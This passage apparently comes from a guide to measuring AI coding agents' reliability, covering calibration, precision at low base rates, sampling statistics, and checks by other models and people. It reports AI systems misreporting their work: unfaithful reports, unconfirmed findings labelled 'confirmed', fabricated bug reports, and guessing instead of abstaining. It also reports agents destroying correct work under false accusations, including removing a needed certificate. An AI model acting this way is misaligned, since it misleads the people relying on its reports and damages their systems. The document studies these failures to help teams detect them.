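The benchmark may exaggerate the overconfidence, because OpenAI later audited the public tasks and judged up to 34 percent of them broken. If no agent could pass those tasks, and the agents would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest, their success rates would be about 53, 33 and 41 percent, still well below the estimates of 73, 77 and 61 percent made after the work.

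### Recalibration, more attempts and permission to abstain

Recalibration means rescaling existing confidence scores to match results. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) examines how much this and two other remedies help. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote Python programs, and the researchers used tests to determine which programs worked. They computed 23 uncertainty measures, most of them from token probabilities. No measure had an AUROC above 0.70 for any model and set of tasks, and the best measure varied.

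On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that make heavy use of software libraries, recalibration cut the Brier score of one model, CodeLlama, from 0.856 to 0.061 (lower is better). But only 6.5 percent of CodeLlama's programs worked, so stating 6.5 percent confidence for every program would also score 0.061. The skill score, which measures improvement over that constant guess, was about 0.001. Recalibration adjusts the confidence values but normally keeps their order, so it can't move a right answer above a wrong one.

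The models wrote up to 50 programs for each of 378 simpler tasks. More attempts helped, but the gains became small after the first few. After 50 attempts, CodeLlama still had about 90 unsolved tasks, and the other models had roughly 45 to 57. Extra attempts also don't show which program is right if there are no tests to run.

Rathnasuriya and Yang then let the models abstain, telling them to answer only if they were more than 95 percent confident, with a high penalty for mistakes and none for "I don't know". In one example, a model had to write a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. Instead of abstaining, it wrote one that checks for a sum of two squares. The researchers saw all four models give wrong answers when they could have abstained, which fits the theory that training rewards guessing, but they don't report how often this happened.

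These models were small and wrote each program without running it, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents. The difference between scaling confidence scores better and making them more informative applies to any tool.

*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), by the same researchers, found a similar pattern in models that only label code. It tested 13 uncertainty measures on seven models trained to recognize vulnerable functions or types of defect. No measure was reliable across both tasks and all models. Expected calibration error ranged from about 2 to 49 percentage points for vulnerabilities and reached 72 points for defects. Many of the measures could still rank predictions usefully. In one case, recalibration cut the error from 12.9 to 2.2 points but hardly changed how well the measure identified predictions to set aside.

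### When repeated runs agree

Coding agents can repeat a wrong fix from run to run, much as models repeat invented package names. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran four models repeatedly on 50 tasks. GPT-5 failed consistently on 19 and Llama 4 on 33. On these tasks, the agents tended to write much the same wrong fix each time. At least three of the four models failed consistently on the same seven tasks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found science questions to which models gave the same wrong answer in every run, even with different prompts. Some of that agreement came from the position of the answer in a multiple-choice list.

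Agreement between samples also becomes less useful as models become more consistent. In *Proxy Confidence* (2026), all five samples agreed on about 95 percent of the problems in one test of tool use, so agreement could not be used to rank those problems. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) cites an audit that found agreement least informative for overconfident frontier models.

One coding agent can be more consistent than another without being more accurate. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same task varied about half as much from run to run as those of Claude Opus 5.5, but Astra earned full credit slightly less often, in 23.4 percent of runs compared with 26.6 percent for Opus.

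Different models can also share a bias. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models, which predicted before the work began whether a patch would pass. The three predictions matched in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

### Do newer models judge themselves better?

Some newer models are much better calibrated, but this varies by model and task. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human tester with internet access (0.105). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, had the worst score.

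In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had agents answer questions about financial documents. When the agents had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90 percent confidence in all 123 of its answers and averaged 98.5 percent, but only 82.9 percent of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90 percent confidence in 97 answers and was close to calibrated on them, averaging 94.5 percent confidence and 94.8 percent accuracy. But when it stated 80 to 89 percent confidence, only 65 percent of its answers were right. The scoring program sometimes marked right answers wrong because of their wording, so the real gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

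Models can overestimate or underestimate their own performance on programming work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs and then guess their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, sometimes in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, often by more than 10 points. On one very difficult program, however, both Opus 5 and Sol guessed around 70 for work that scored below 15.

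At least some newer models still overestimate their chances of success before starting a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

The best evidence that stated confidence can rank correct answers above wrong ones comes from web research. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on questions that took many searches to answer. The models' final stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, better than token probabilities and usually better than agreement across eight runs. Halfway through, no signal the researchers tracked exceeded 0.60. The models often abandoned one line of search for another, so an early confidence score could refer to an approach they later dropped.

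That 0.85 is far above what Kaddour and colleagues found for code. This may be because a researcher who finds a page matching every clue has good evidence of success, while a patch can look right until someone runs it. The models and prompts also differed. None of these studies measured the stated confidence of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so teams that use them need to measure it themselves.

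### Plotting a team's own cases

The shop's engineers can collect the data while they check diagnoses. For each one, they ask the model a specific question, such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that a slow mail server caused Tuesday's duplicates?" They record the answer before anyone investigates and add the verdict later. They should check a random selection of diagnoses, including confident ones, because checking only the doubtful ones would leave the high-confidence end of the plot empty.

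Suppose they have checked 60 diagnoses:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Average stated | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 10 | 60% | 6 | 60% |
| 70–89% | 20 | 80% | 13 | 65% |
| 90–100% | 30 | 95% | 21 | 70% |

They plot each group's average stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its diagnoses that were right on the vertical axis, then draw a diagonal line where the two are equal. The first point lies on the line, and the other two fall 15 and 25 percentage points below it, so the agent is overconfident when it states high confidence. The plot is rough, since chance could move the share in a group of ten diagnoses by about 30 percentage points either way.

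If every diagnosis had its group's average confidence, the Brier score would be 0.26. Stating 67 percent every time, the overall share of right diagnoses, would score 0.22, so the skill is about −0.17. The engineers could recalibrate by reading 95 percent as 70 percent, 80 as 65 and 60 as 60, which would raise the skill on the same cases to about 0.01. The adjusted confidence would match the actual accuracy, but it would barely help to tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

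Facts and diagnoses need separate plots. If facts are easier and get higher confidence numbers, a combined plot can make the agent look good at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right, even if it can't tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. The engineers also need new data after a model update. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared a model before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions. Wrong programs tended to have higher token probabilities than right ones before this training, and lower ones after it.

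### What a confidence figure can decide

If a team's own cases show that the agent tends to state higher confidence in correct claims than in wrong ones, the team can use stated confidence to decide what to check first. An engineer with an hour to review twenty claims would start with the least confident ones, but move up any that could do serious harm if wrong. If stated confidence doesn't separate correct claims from wrong ones well, as in the shop's table, it is better to order the claims by possible harm.

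An agent's low confidence at the end of a run can also be a reason to start again. Li and colleagues found that in web research, repeating finished low-confidence runs worked better than interrupting runs partway through. For code, asking the agent to list possible faults may be more useful than asking for a confidence score, because an engineer can check each fault.

It is still risky to skip checks on answers above a confidence threshold. If Sánchez had accepted every answer stated at 90 percent confidence or more, all 123 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would have passed, including the 21 that the scoring program marked wrong. Raising the threshold doesn't always help. Of the programs CodeLlama wrote for BigCodeBench, none of the 10 percent with the highest average token probability worked.

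A team that can't check every claim can let through those where an error would do little harm and be easy to undo. Checking a random sample of them, including ones the model stated confidently, lets the team estimate how many errors it is accepting.

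## False alarms, rare faults and the number of cases to test

In most projects, few of the changes an AI code reviewer examines contain a serious fault. Because sound changes far outnumber faulty ones, even a reviewer that seldom flags sound code can raise more false alarms than true ones.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of reported faults that are real. Recall is the share of real faults that the tool reports. The base rate is how common the fault is in the material the tool examines.

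Suppose the online shop's engineers run a reviewer on 1,000 changes. It catches 90 percent of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 6 percent of the sound ones, a false alarm rate close to the lower of Farrag's two estimates for current models.

| | 2% faulty | 20% faulty | 50% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 20 | 200 | 500 |
| True alarms | 18 | 180 | 450 |
| False alarms | about 59 | 48 | 30 |
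| Precision | 18 ÷ 77 ≈ 23% | 180 ÷ 228 ≈ 79% | 450 ÷ 480 ≈ 94% |
| Right verdicts, of all changes | 94% | 93% | 92% |

The reviewer is equally good in all three columns, and its share of right verdicts is nearly the same. But when 2 percent of the changes are faulty, more than three in four alarms are false. A program that approved everything would give the right verdict on 98 percent of those changes and would never find a fault.

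With base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

At a base rate of 2 percent, raising recall from 90 to 100 percent lifts precision only from 23 to 25 percent. To make half the alarms true, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 6 to about 1.8 percent.

Test sets often contain one faulty program for every sound one, as in the collections Jin and Chen used. That corresponds to the right-hand column, so a team will get lower precision on its own changes. In *CIVER*, a paper submitted to a 2027 conference, Song, Haque and colleagues report 77 percent accuracy in telling defective code from its repaired version, where guessing would score 50 percent. The result is evidence that the method can recognize defects, but real pull requests don't come with a repaired version and usually contain no defect.

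The base rate also changes over time. If the shop starts running its tests before the review, fewer faulty changes reach the reviewer, and the reviewer's precision falls even though the tool hasn't changed.

### The curl project's record

curl is an open-source program and library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes what became of the security reports the project receives. The reports claim to have found vulnerabilities, meaning faults that an attacker could exploit, and the curl team decides which claims are right.

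| Date | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Reports from the public, with a reward for real finds | Somewhat more than 15% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | The same, with many invented by AI | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | Reports from the public, without a reward, almost all AI-assisted | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | One scan by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos | 1 of 5 |
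| August 2026 | 29 reports from the security company AISLE | 6 within days |
| November 2026 | One scan by Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 5 of 45 (11.1%) |

The first two figures come from *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). The reward programme had run since 2019 on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, and had paid for 87 real vulnerabilities. By 2025 the team was spending much of its time on reports of faults that didn't exist. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report from May 2025 about curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol. The report included a test program and debugger output, but the debugger output was fake and the supposedly faulty function wasn't in curl. Stenberg had meanwhile used AI tools to find more than 100 real bugs that other methods had missed, so the tools could already be useful when someone checked their output.

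The project stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026 and moved its reports to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March because GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed. Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) puts the confirmed share at 15 to 16 percent, at least as high as before the flood of AI-written reports.

In May, someone with access to Claude Mythos used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the results to Stenberg, who describes them in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The model listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", although nobody on the curl team had confirmed them. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary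 bug. The scan also found about twenty problems that the model classed as ordinary bugs, and almost none of those were false alarms.

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more. AISLE then ran its system and sent 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that the curl team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. Fort works for AISLE, which sells this service, but the curl team judged the reports. At least six vulnerabilities therefore remained when two strong tools found nothing more.

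The November scan shows how much precision depends on what counts as a hit. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team judged 36 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. Another was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Precision was therefore 11 percent for vulnerabilities but 91 percent for real problems of any kind. A maintainer looking for bugs to fix can use such a list, but it isn't precise enough for deciding whether to wake a colleague at night.

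### What the curl record can and cannot show

In January 2026, fewer than one in twenty AI-written security reports was right, so a project had good evidence for discarding them. By April, about one in every six or seven described a real vulnerability, which the same rule would have discarded. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring, and that AI was involved in every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months. Reports still often describe an ordinary bug as a vulnerability, though Stenberg adds that human reporters do this too. A precision figure for AI tools therefore needs a date, because a team that relies on last year's figure may reject good reports or prepare for the wrong kind of error.

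The record is much weaker evidence about any particular tool. Reporters rarely name the model they used. The rewards also ended shortly before the reports improved, so some of the improvement may have come from people no longer having a reason to submit junk. People may also have worked on a report before it reached curl. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company's work with 35 published vulnerabilities and mentions the "team of skilled humans" behind it, so that count reflects the tool and its operators together.

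The scans didn't cover the same code, either. Before Mythos ran, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, which left fewer and harder faults to find. By November the curl team had also raised its threshold for classifying a fault as a low-severity vulnerability, so some reports it rejected then might have counted in April. Even without these changes, it would be a mistake to compare Mythos's 20 percent with the later scanner's 11 percent, because one success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 72 percent.

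Precision also doesn't measure the number of reports, which determines the workload. In late October, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. In response, the project moved reports of low and medium severity to its public issue list, where anyone can help assess them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the vendor Contrast Security in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, not including any fixes.

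### How often developers accept review comments

Measuring precision in everyday code review takes a lot of work, because someone has to decide whether each comment is right. Counting how often developers accept the comments is easier. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) did this for 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects on GitHub.

| Reviewer | Comments | Resolved | Share of resolved comments that concern functional defects |
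|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 18.1% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 88% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 88.6% |

A comment counted as resolved if someone had marked its discussion thread as resolved on GitHub. Developers can do that after fixing the problem or to clear away a comment they are ignoring, so 72.9 percent isn't Copilot's precision. Unresolved comments aren't necessarily wrong either. The researchers read 470 discussions under unresolved comments. In 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment without closing the thread, in 67 the developer rejected it as incorrect, and in 112 the code was intentional. Most unresolved comments have no explanation, because developers replied to only 1,056 of 15,652.

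The table is also a poor ranking of the three products, because agreeing to reword a code comment is a smaller decision than agreeing that a program is broken. Many of Copilot's resolved comments were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code, while those from Cursor and Codex were mostly about defects.

Convenience probably matters too. The best predictor of whether developers would resolve a comment was whether it included a ready-made edit, and long comments were less likely to be resolved. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 56.6 percent of the discussions that AI reviewers started contained such an edit, compared with 20.8 percent of those started by people. Acceptance also varies widely between settings. Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier work by Goldman and colleagues in which 60 to 70 percent of AI comments stayed unresolved.

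Expert labels are a stricter test than acceptance. AACR-Bench contains 200 real pull requests and 1,505 review comments that experts have verified. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score review tools by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. With the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code scored 11.6 percent and the researchers' own tool scored 25.1 percent. A low F1 can come from wrong comments or missed problems, so these figures don't show what share of the comments was right. The researchers had an interest in the result, and both scores may be too low if the benchmark counts correct comments that aren't on the experts' list as errors.

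*CR-Bench-v2* uses a looser standard, in which any comment that a judge model finds useful counts in the reviewer's favour. Gemini Code Assist could therefore do well on usefulness while missing most of the known defects. Judgements of usefulness are also partly subjective. When three experienced developers labelled the same 60 comments, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is full agreement.

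So the shop's engineers have to check a random sample of their tool's comments to estimate what share of its alarms is real, because neither an acceptance rate nor a benchmark measures that share.

### What a small sample allows

Suppose the engineers check 30 claims and find no errors. If the tool were wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance of drawing 30 right claims in a row would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

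A model that makes no errors on 30 claims can still have a true error rate of nearly 10 percent. By a common convention, a clean sample doesn't rule out an error rate that would produce one at least 5 percent of the time. For 30 claims, solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives a limit of p ≈ 0.095. Dividing 3 by the number of claims gives almost the same answer. A clean sample of 100 claims lowers the limit to about 3 percent, and it takes 300 to lower it to 1 percent.

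When the sample does contain errors, a confidence interval gives the range of true error rates that fit the result. Three errors in 30 claims is a rate of 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 27 percent. A team that reports only the 10 percent leaves out that a quarter of the claims could be wrong.

Recall is harder to estimate when faults are rare, because only faulty cases count towards it. With a base rate of 2 percent, 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty. Catching 18 of them is a recall of 90 percent, with an interval from 68 to 99 percent. At the same base rate, a trial with 50 changes has a 36 percent chance of including no faulty ones, in which case it can't measure recall.

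The engineers can get around this by estimating recall with planted defects, the false-alarm rate with a sample of ordinary changes, and the base rate from their own history of faults, then combining the three in the formula for precision. Planted defects tend to be easier to find than real ones, so the estimates of recall and precision will probably be a little too high.

### Claims from the same answer

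These calculations treat the 30 claims as independent. If they come from six answers with five claims each, they probably aren't, because misreading one file can make several claims wrong. In the extreme case, the claims in each answer are either all right or all wrong. The engineers have then checked only six independent cases, and finding no errors is consistent with an error rate of up to 39 percent.

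Most samples lie somewhere in between. Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster, and a standard approximation for the number of independent claims a sample is worth is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of claims, m is the number per answer, and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer, from 0 for independent claims to 1 for claims that always share the same verdict. With ρ = 0.25, the 30 claims are worth 30 ÷ 2 = 15, and a clean sample allows an error rate of about 18 percent. Checking one claim from each of 30 answers would be more informative than checking five from each of six.

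Published intervals often don't account for clustered errors. Leith's interval for facts, 93.3 to 95.2 percent, is about what you would get by treating all 2,461 claims as independent, although they came from at most 678 responses. If errors cluster within responses, the true uncertainty is larger.

*CR-Bench-v2* handles the problem with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The researchers tested reviewers on 174 of the benchmark's pull requests. A program then drew 174 pull requests at random from that set, allowing repeats and keeping all the comments on each one together. It recalculated the score and repeated the process 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. This method accounts for similarities between comments on the same pull request, but not between pull requests from the same project, and 63 of the 174 came from Django.

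A bootstrap fails when a sample contains no errors, because every redrawn sample also contains none and the interval shrinks to zero. The calculation with (1 − p)³⁰ is the right one in that case.

Repeated runs form clusters too, so running a tool five times on 40 cases doesn't turn them into 200 cases.

### Comparing two tools

If two tools review different changes, the one with the easier changes may look better. Giving both tools the same cases removes the difference in difficulty. The shop's engineers could take 40 past incidents with known causes and have tools A and B diagnose each one.

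| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 24 | 9 |
| A wrong | 3 | 4 |

Tool A is right in 33 of 40 cases and tool B in 27, a lead of 15 percentage points for A. In 28 cases, both tools are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't help to choose between them. Of the other 12 cases, only A is right in 9 and only B is right in 3.

If the tools were equally good, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, and 299 of them have nine or more heads:

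(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.073.

The engineers double this because B could have led by as much, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. Two equally good tools would produce a split at least this uneven in about one trial in seven, so the result is weak evidence that A is better. It also isn't evidence that the tools are equal. An approximate 95 percent interval for A's lead runs from −1 to 31 percentage points.

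A single case can change how the comparison looks. If one of B's three wins had gone to A, the split would have been 10 to 2 and the p-value about 0.04, below the 0.05 threshold that many researchers use. So someone should recheck the labels of the 12 deciding cases before anyone draws a conclusion.

Larger trials have the same difficulty when the difference is small. *CR-Bench-v2* compared a reviewer that answers once with one that criticizes and revises its own review, on the same pull requests. With GPT-5.2, revising raised the share of defects found by 2.9 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on which of three judge models did the scoring. None of those gains was statistically significant, even with 174 cases. With GPT-5-mini, the gains were 6.9 to 12.6 points, and all three were significant.

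The judges agreed more on which version was ahead than on the scores. A team should therefore use the same judge for both tools, and shouldn't compare a score from its own judge with one a vendor publishes.

To settle the question, the shop would need more cases. Suppose the tools differ on 30 percent of cases, as in the trial, and A's true win rate on those cases is three in four. About 100 cases would then give an 80 percent chance of a p-value below 0.05. If both tools cost the same and switching back is easy, the engineers can reasonably pick A based on the 9 to 3 split. If A costs three times as much, they should test more cases before paying for it.

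## Checks by another model and by human readers

Most teams don't have time to check hundreds of claims by hand, so a second model or a colleague with only a few minutes does much of the checking. The check is useful only if it can catch errors in the first analysis.

### What makes a check independent

A check is independent of an analysis if it doesn't share the analysis's sources of error. Suppose an old design document gives the timeout of the shop's email queue as 60 seconds, but the code sets it to 30. An agent reads the document and reports 60, and a second agent from a different company reads it and agrees. Their agreement isn't evidence about the code. A new session of the first agent would find the error if it put a job in the queue and timed it, even though it uses the same model.

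A checker can be independent with respect to one error but not another. Using a different model helps when the error comes from training, such as a common misconception, but not when both models read the same outdated document. A checker, whether a person or a model, may also repeat the first agent's mistake after reading its reasoning.

A checker can read the code, a log or a transcript and reason about whether the claim holds, or run a test and observe the result. A checker that misunderstands the code will probably reach the wrong verdict by reading alone. A test reduces this risk because its result depends on what the code does, not on what the checker believes. But a misunderstanding can still lead someone to choose the wrong test or misinterpret its result.

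### A model that compares reports with transcripts

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in an agent's report. It checks the claims by reading only the complete report and the transcript up to the report. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

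FaithDetector's instructions also included the kinds of unfaithful claim the researchers had found in earlier cases. It had to pick out the checkable claims, compare them with the records, and return verdicts with evidence and reasons. The plain request included none of this. The test covered 2,356 claims.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
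| Unfaithful claims found, of about 484 | about 421 | about 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of about 1,872 | about 42 | about 78 |

The counts in the last two rows follow from the published rates. Because both methods used the same model, the improvement came from the instructions. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the model given the plain request found nothing clearly wrong in that part of the report.

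A model asked "Can you find any?" can give two or three examples and stop. The researchers counted every unfaithful claim the model didn't flag as a miss, so part of the difference in recall probably arose because the plain request didn't make the model check every claim. Even without a list of known error types, a team can ask its checking model for a verdict and quoted evidence on each claim.

The comparison may somewhat overstate FaithDetector's performance. The same research team defined the error types, labelled the test reports and built the detector, which gave it an advantage in matching the labellers' judgments of what was unfaithful. Claude models wrote most of the sessions in that collection, so the figures don't show how well a model checks reports from its own family. A detector that only reads the transcript also can't supply evidence missing from it. It can point out that an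 agent tested a plugin with a mock client, but it can't check whether the plugin starts with the real one.

### Ten reviewers and one test

Adding more readers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search in which large numbers of AI agents looked for faults in security libraries, compilers and technical standards. More than 80 agents took part in the first search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and they reported a flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages. Ten agents assigned to review the finding, including one from a stronger model tier, all confirmed it.

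The agents had in mind an attack in which someone sends altered copies of an encrypted message and watches how the receiving program responds. If the program responds differently when the decrypted data has the right format, the attacker can gradually work out the content. The agents assumed that data in the right format meant the program had recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered copy can decrypt to data in the right format that contains a wrong key. The wrong key then fails a later integrity check, and the program responds as it would to data in the wrong format, so the attacker learns nothing.

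A separate agent session that hadn't seen the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so the flaw didn't exist.

The ten reviewers shared an assumption, so their ten votes provided little more information than one. Agreement among independent reviewers would have been strong evidence. Even if each accepted half of all false findings, all ten would accept the same one only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Agarwal cites a 2025 study in which pairs of language models gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, and more capable models had more errors in common.

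Reviewers can also be wrong when they all reject a finding. In the same project, every reviewer dismissed a fault in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, assigned to look for ways to exploit the fault, found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger. The fault was later published as a vulnerability.

A model from another family can catch some errors that models in the same family share. For libfuse, a library for building file systems, OpenAI's Codex found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved. That is a small sample from one person's project, and Agarwal didn't measure separately how much each kind of check contributed. A fresh session with a model from the same family can also help. Three agents reading the same cryptographic specification made the same mistake about byte order, and a stronger agent corrected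 it without having seen their reasoning.

Tests can also give wrong results. One test program seemed to confirm a leak in wolfSSL, another encryption library, but it had detected its own computation. A tester can guard against this by running the same program on a version of the library that can't have the fault. If the program still reports a leak, the program itself is producing the result.

### When an assurance ends the search

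A checking model often gets notes from another tool along with the code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when those notes are wrong. They took notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and falsified some of them. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four Chinese vendors, using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair contained a vulnerable function and its repaired version.

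Some false notes described a missing safety check as present. According to one, the code checks a number on line 12 before using it, but line 12 contained only "return -1;". Other notes were false alarms that described the check as still missing from a repaired function.

False assurances did more harm than false alarms. DeepSeek's chat model detected 75 percent of vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64 percent when given false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop for any model was 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. On repaired functions, they raised the DeepSeek model's share of right verdicts from 67 to 79 percent, because the alarm led it to look for the check and find it. When given an assurance, the models more often repeated the note as fact and moved on.

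The DeepSeek model could usually have found the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each note separately, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. False assurances had little influence on some models' verdicts because those models flagged nearly every function as vulnerable.

Telling the model to treat the assurances as claims to verify did not reliably help. It raised detection from 64 to 82 percent on the first set of functions, but only from 38 to 45 percent on a new set, a gain that could be due to chance. A better method was to check the notes in a separate call and then show the auditing model which ones the code contradicted. On another new set, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent. Qwen-plus's detection rose from 78 to 84 percent, which could also be due to chance.

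True notes added only about 2 percentage points to accuracy. Test results also gave little help to the reviewers in Farrag's study. A team therefore risks more than it gains by passing an analyser's unchecked guarantees to a model.

Coding agents' reports contain many assurances, such as "every caller validates the order number". A second agent probably accepts these as readily as it accepts notes from an analyser, though Liu and Gao didn't test this. The shop's engineers could have a separate session check each assurance against the code, then give the reviewer the results along with the change.

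### Why "are you sure?" is not a test

The easiest second check is to ask the agent whether it is sure. The agent may then change its answer because it found an error or because the user seemed dissatisfied.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents give in when they are right. In each of 365 tasks, the agent either inherited correct work or completed and verified it itself, then encountered a false accusation that the work had caused a later problem. The agent could find evidence that supported the work, but the facts that would refute the accusation were in systems it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for those facts. The researchers measured damage by replaying a fixed set of events, such as connections to a server, and counting the failures.

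They ran 14 models in Claude Code, including these six:

| Model | Accepted at least part of the blame | Damaged the correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

An agent can correctly explain why its work is right and still undo it. In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would shut off encrypted connections, but removed it anyway. Claude Opus 5 gave in less often, but in 59 percent of the runs where it did damage, it had already cited the evidence that supported the work.

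Agents resisted the accusation with evidence about 7 percentage points less often when they had just verified their work than when they had inherited it, although the average damage was slightly lower.

This makes an agent's admission of error weak evidence that it made one. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's claims are wrong, an engineer questions claims at random, and the agent admits 90 percent of its real errors. If it also gives in on 41 percent of its correct claims, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of its admissions that concern a real error is

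(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.41) ≈ 0.20.

At Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 3.5 percent, the share is 74 percent. Engineers usually question claims that already look doubtful, so an admission is more credible. If half of the questioned claims are wrong, the share for GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 20 to 69 percent.

These calculations are only illustrations. Mao and colleagues tested only false accusations, so the 90 percent is an assumption, and many of their accusations were more forceful than "are you sure?" They also didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Still, anyone counting errors should treat an admission as a reason to check the claim, not as proof of an error. Yang and colleagues used admissions to find unfaithful reports, then checked each disputed claim against the records before classifying it.

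An agent that stands by its answer when questioned may still be wrong, since whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. It is more useful to ask for evidence without hinting that the answer is wrong, such as "Which command output shows that the queue gave the job to a second worker?" The engineer can then inspect that output. Engineers can also test how easily their agent gives in by questioning ten claims they have already confirmed. If it retracts four of them, its retractions of other claims are only weak evidence that those claims were wrong.

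Teams can also limit the damage by requiring the agent to present new, checkable evidence before it undoes verified work. When the researchers added this rule for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the share of damaged runs fell from 41.9 to 13.2 percent. When they blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user reconfirmed the command, the share fell to 11.9 percent. Because every accusation in the test was false, the results don't show how often these measures would delay a needed correction.

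### What people catch when they read

People bring knowledge that a model may lack, but they miss errors when they see only the tool's account of its analysis. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science judged eight AI analyses of a fictional television company's sales. They read plain-language descriptions of what the AI's code had done and found. The researchers had corrected these descriptions to match the code.

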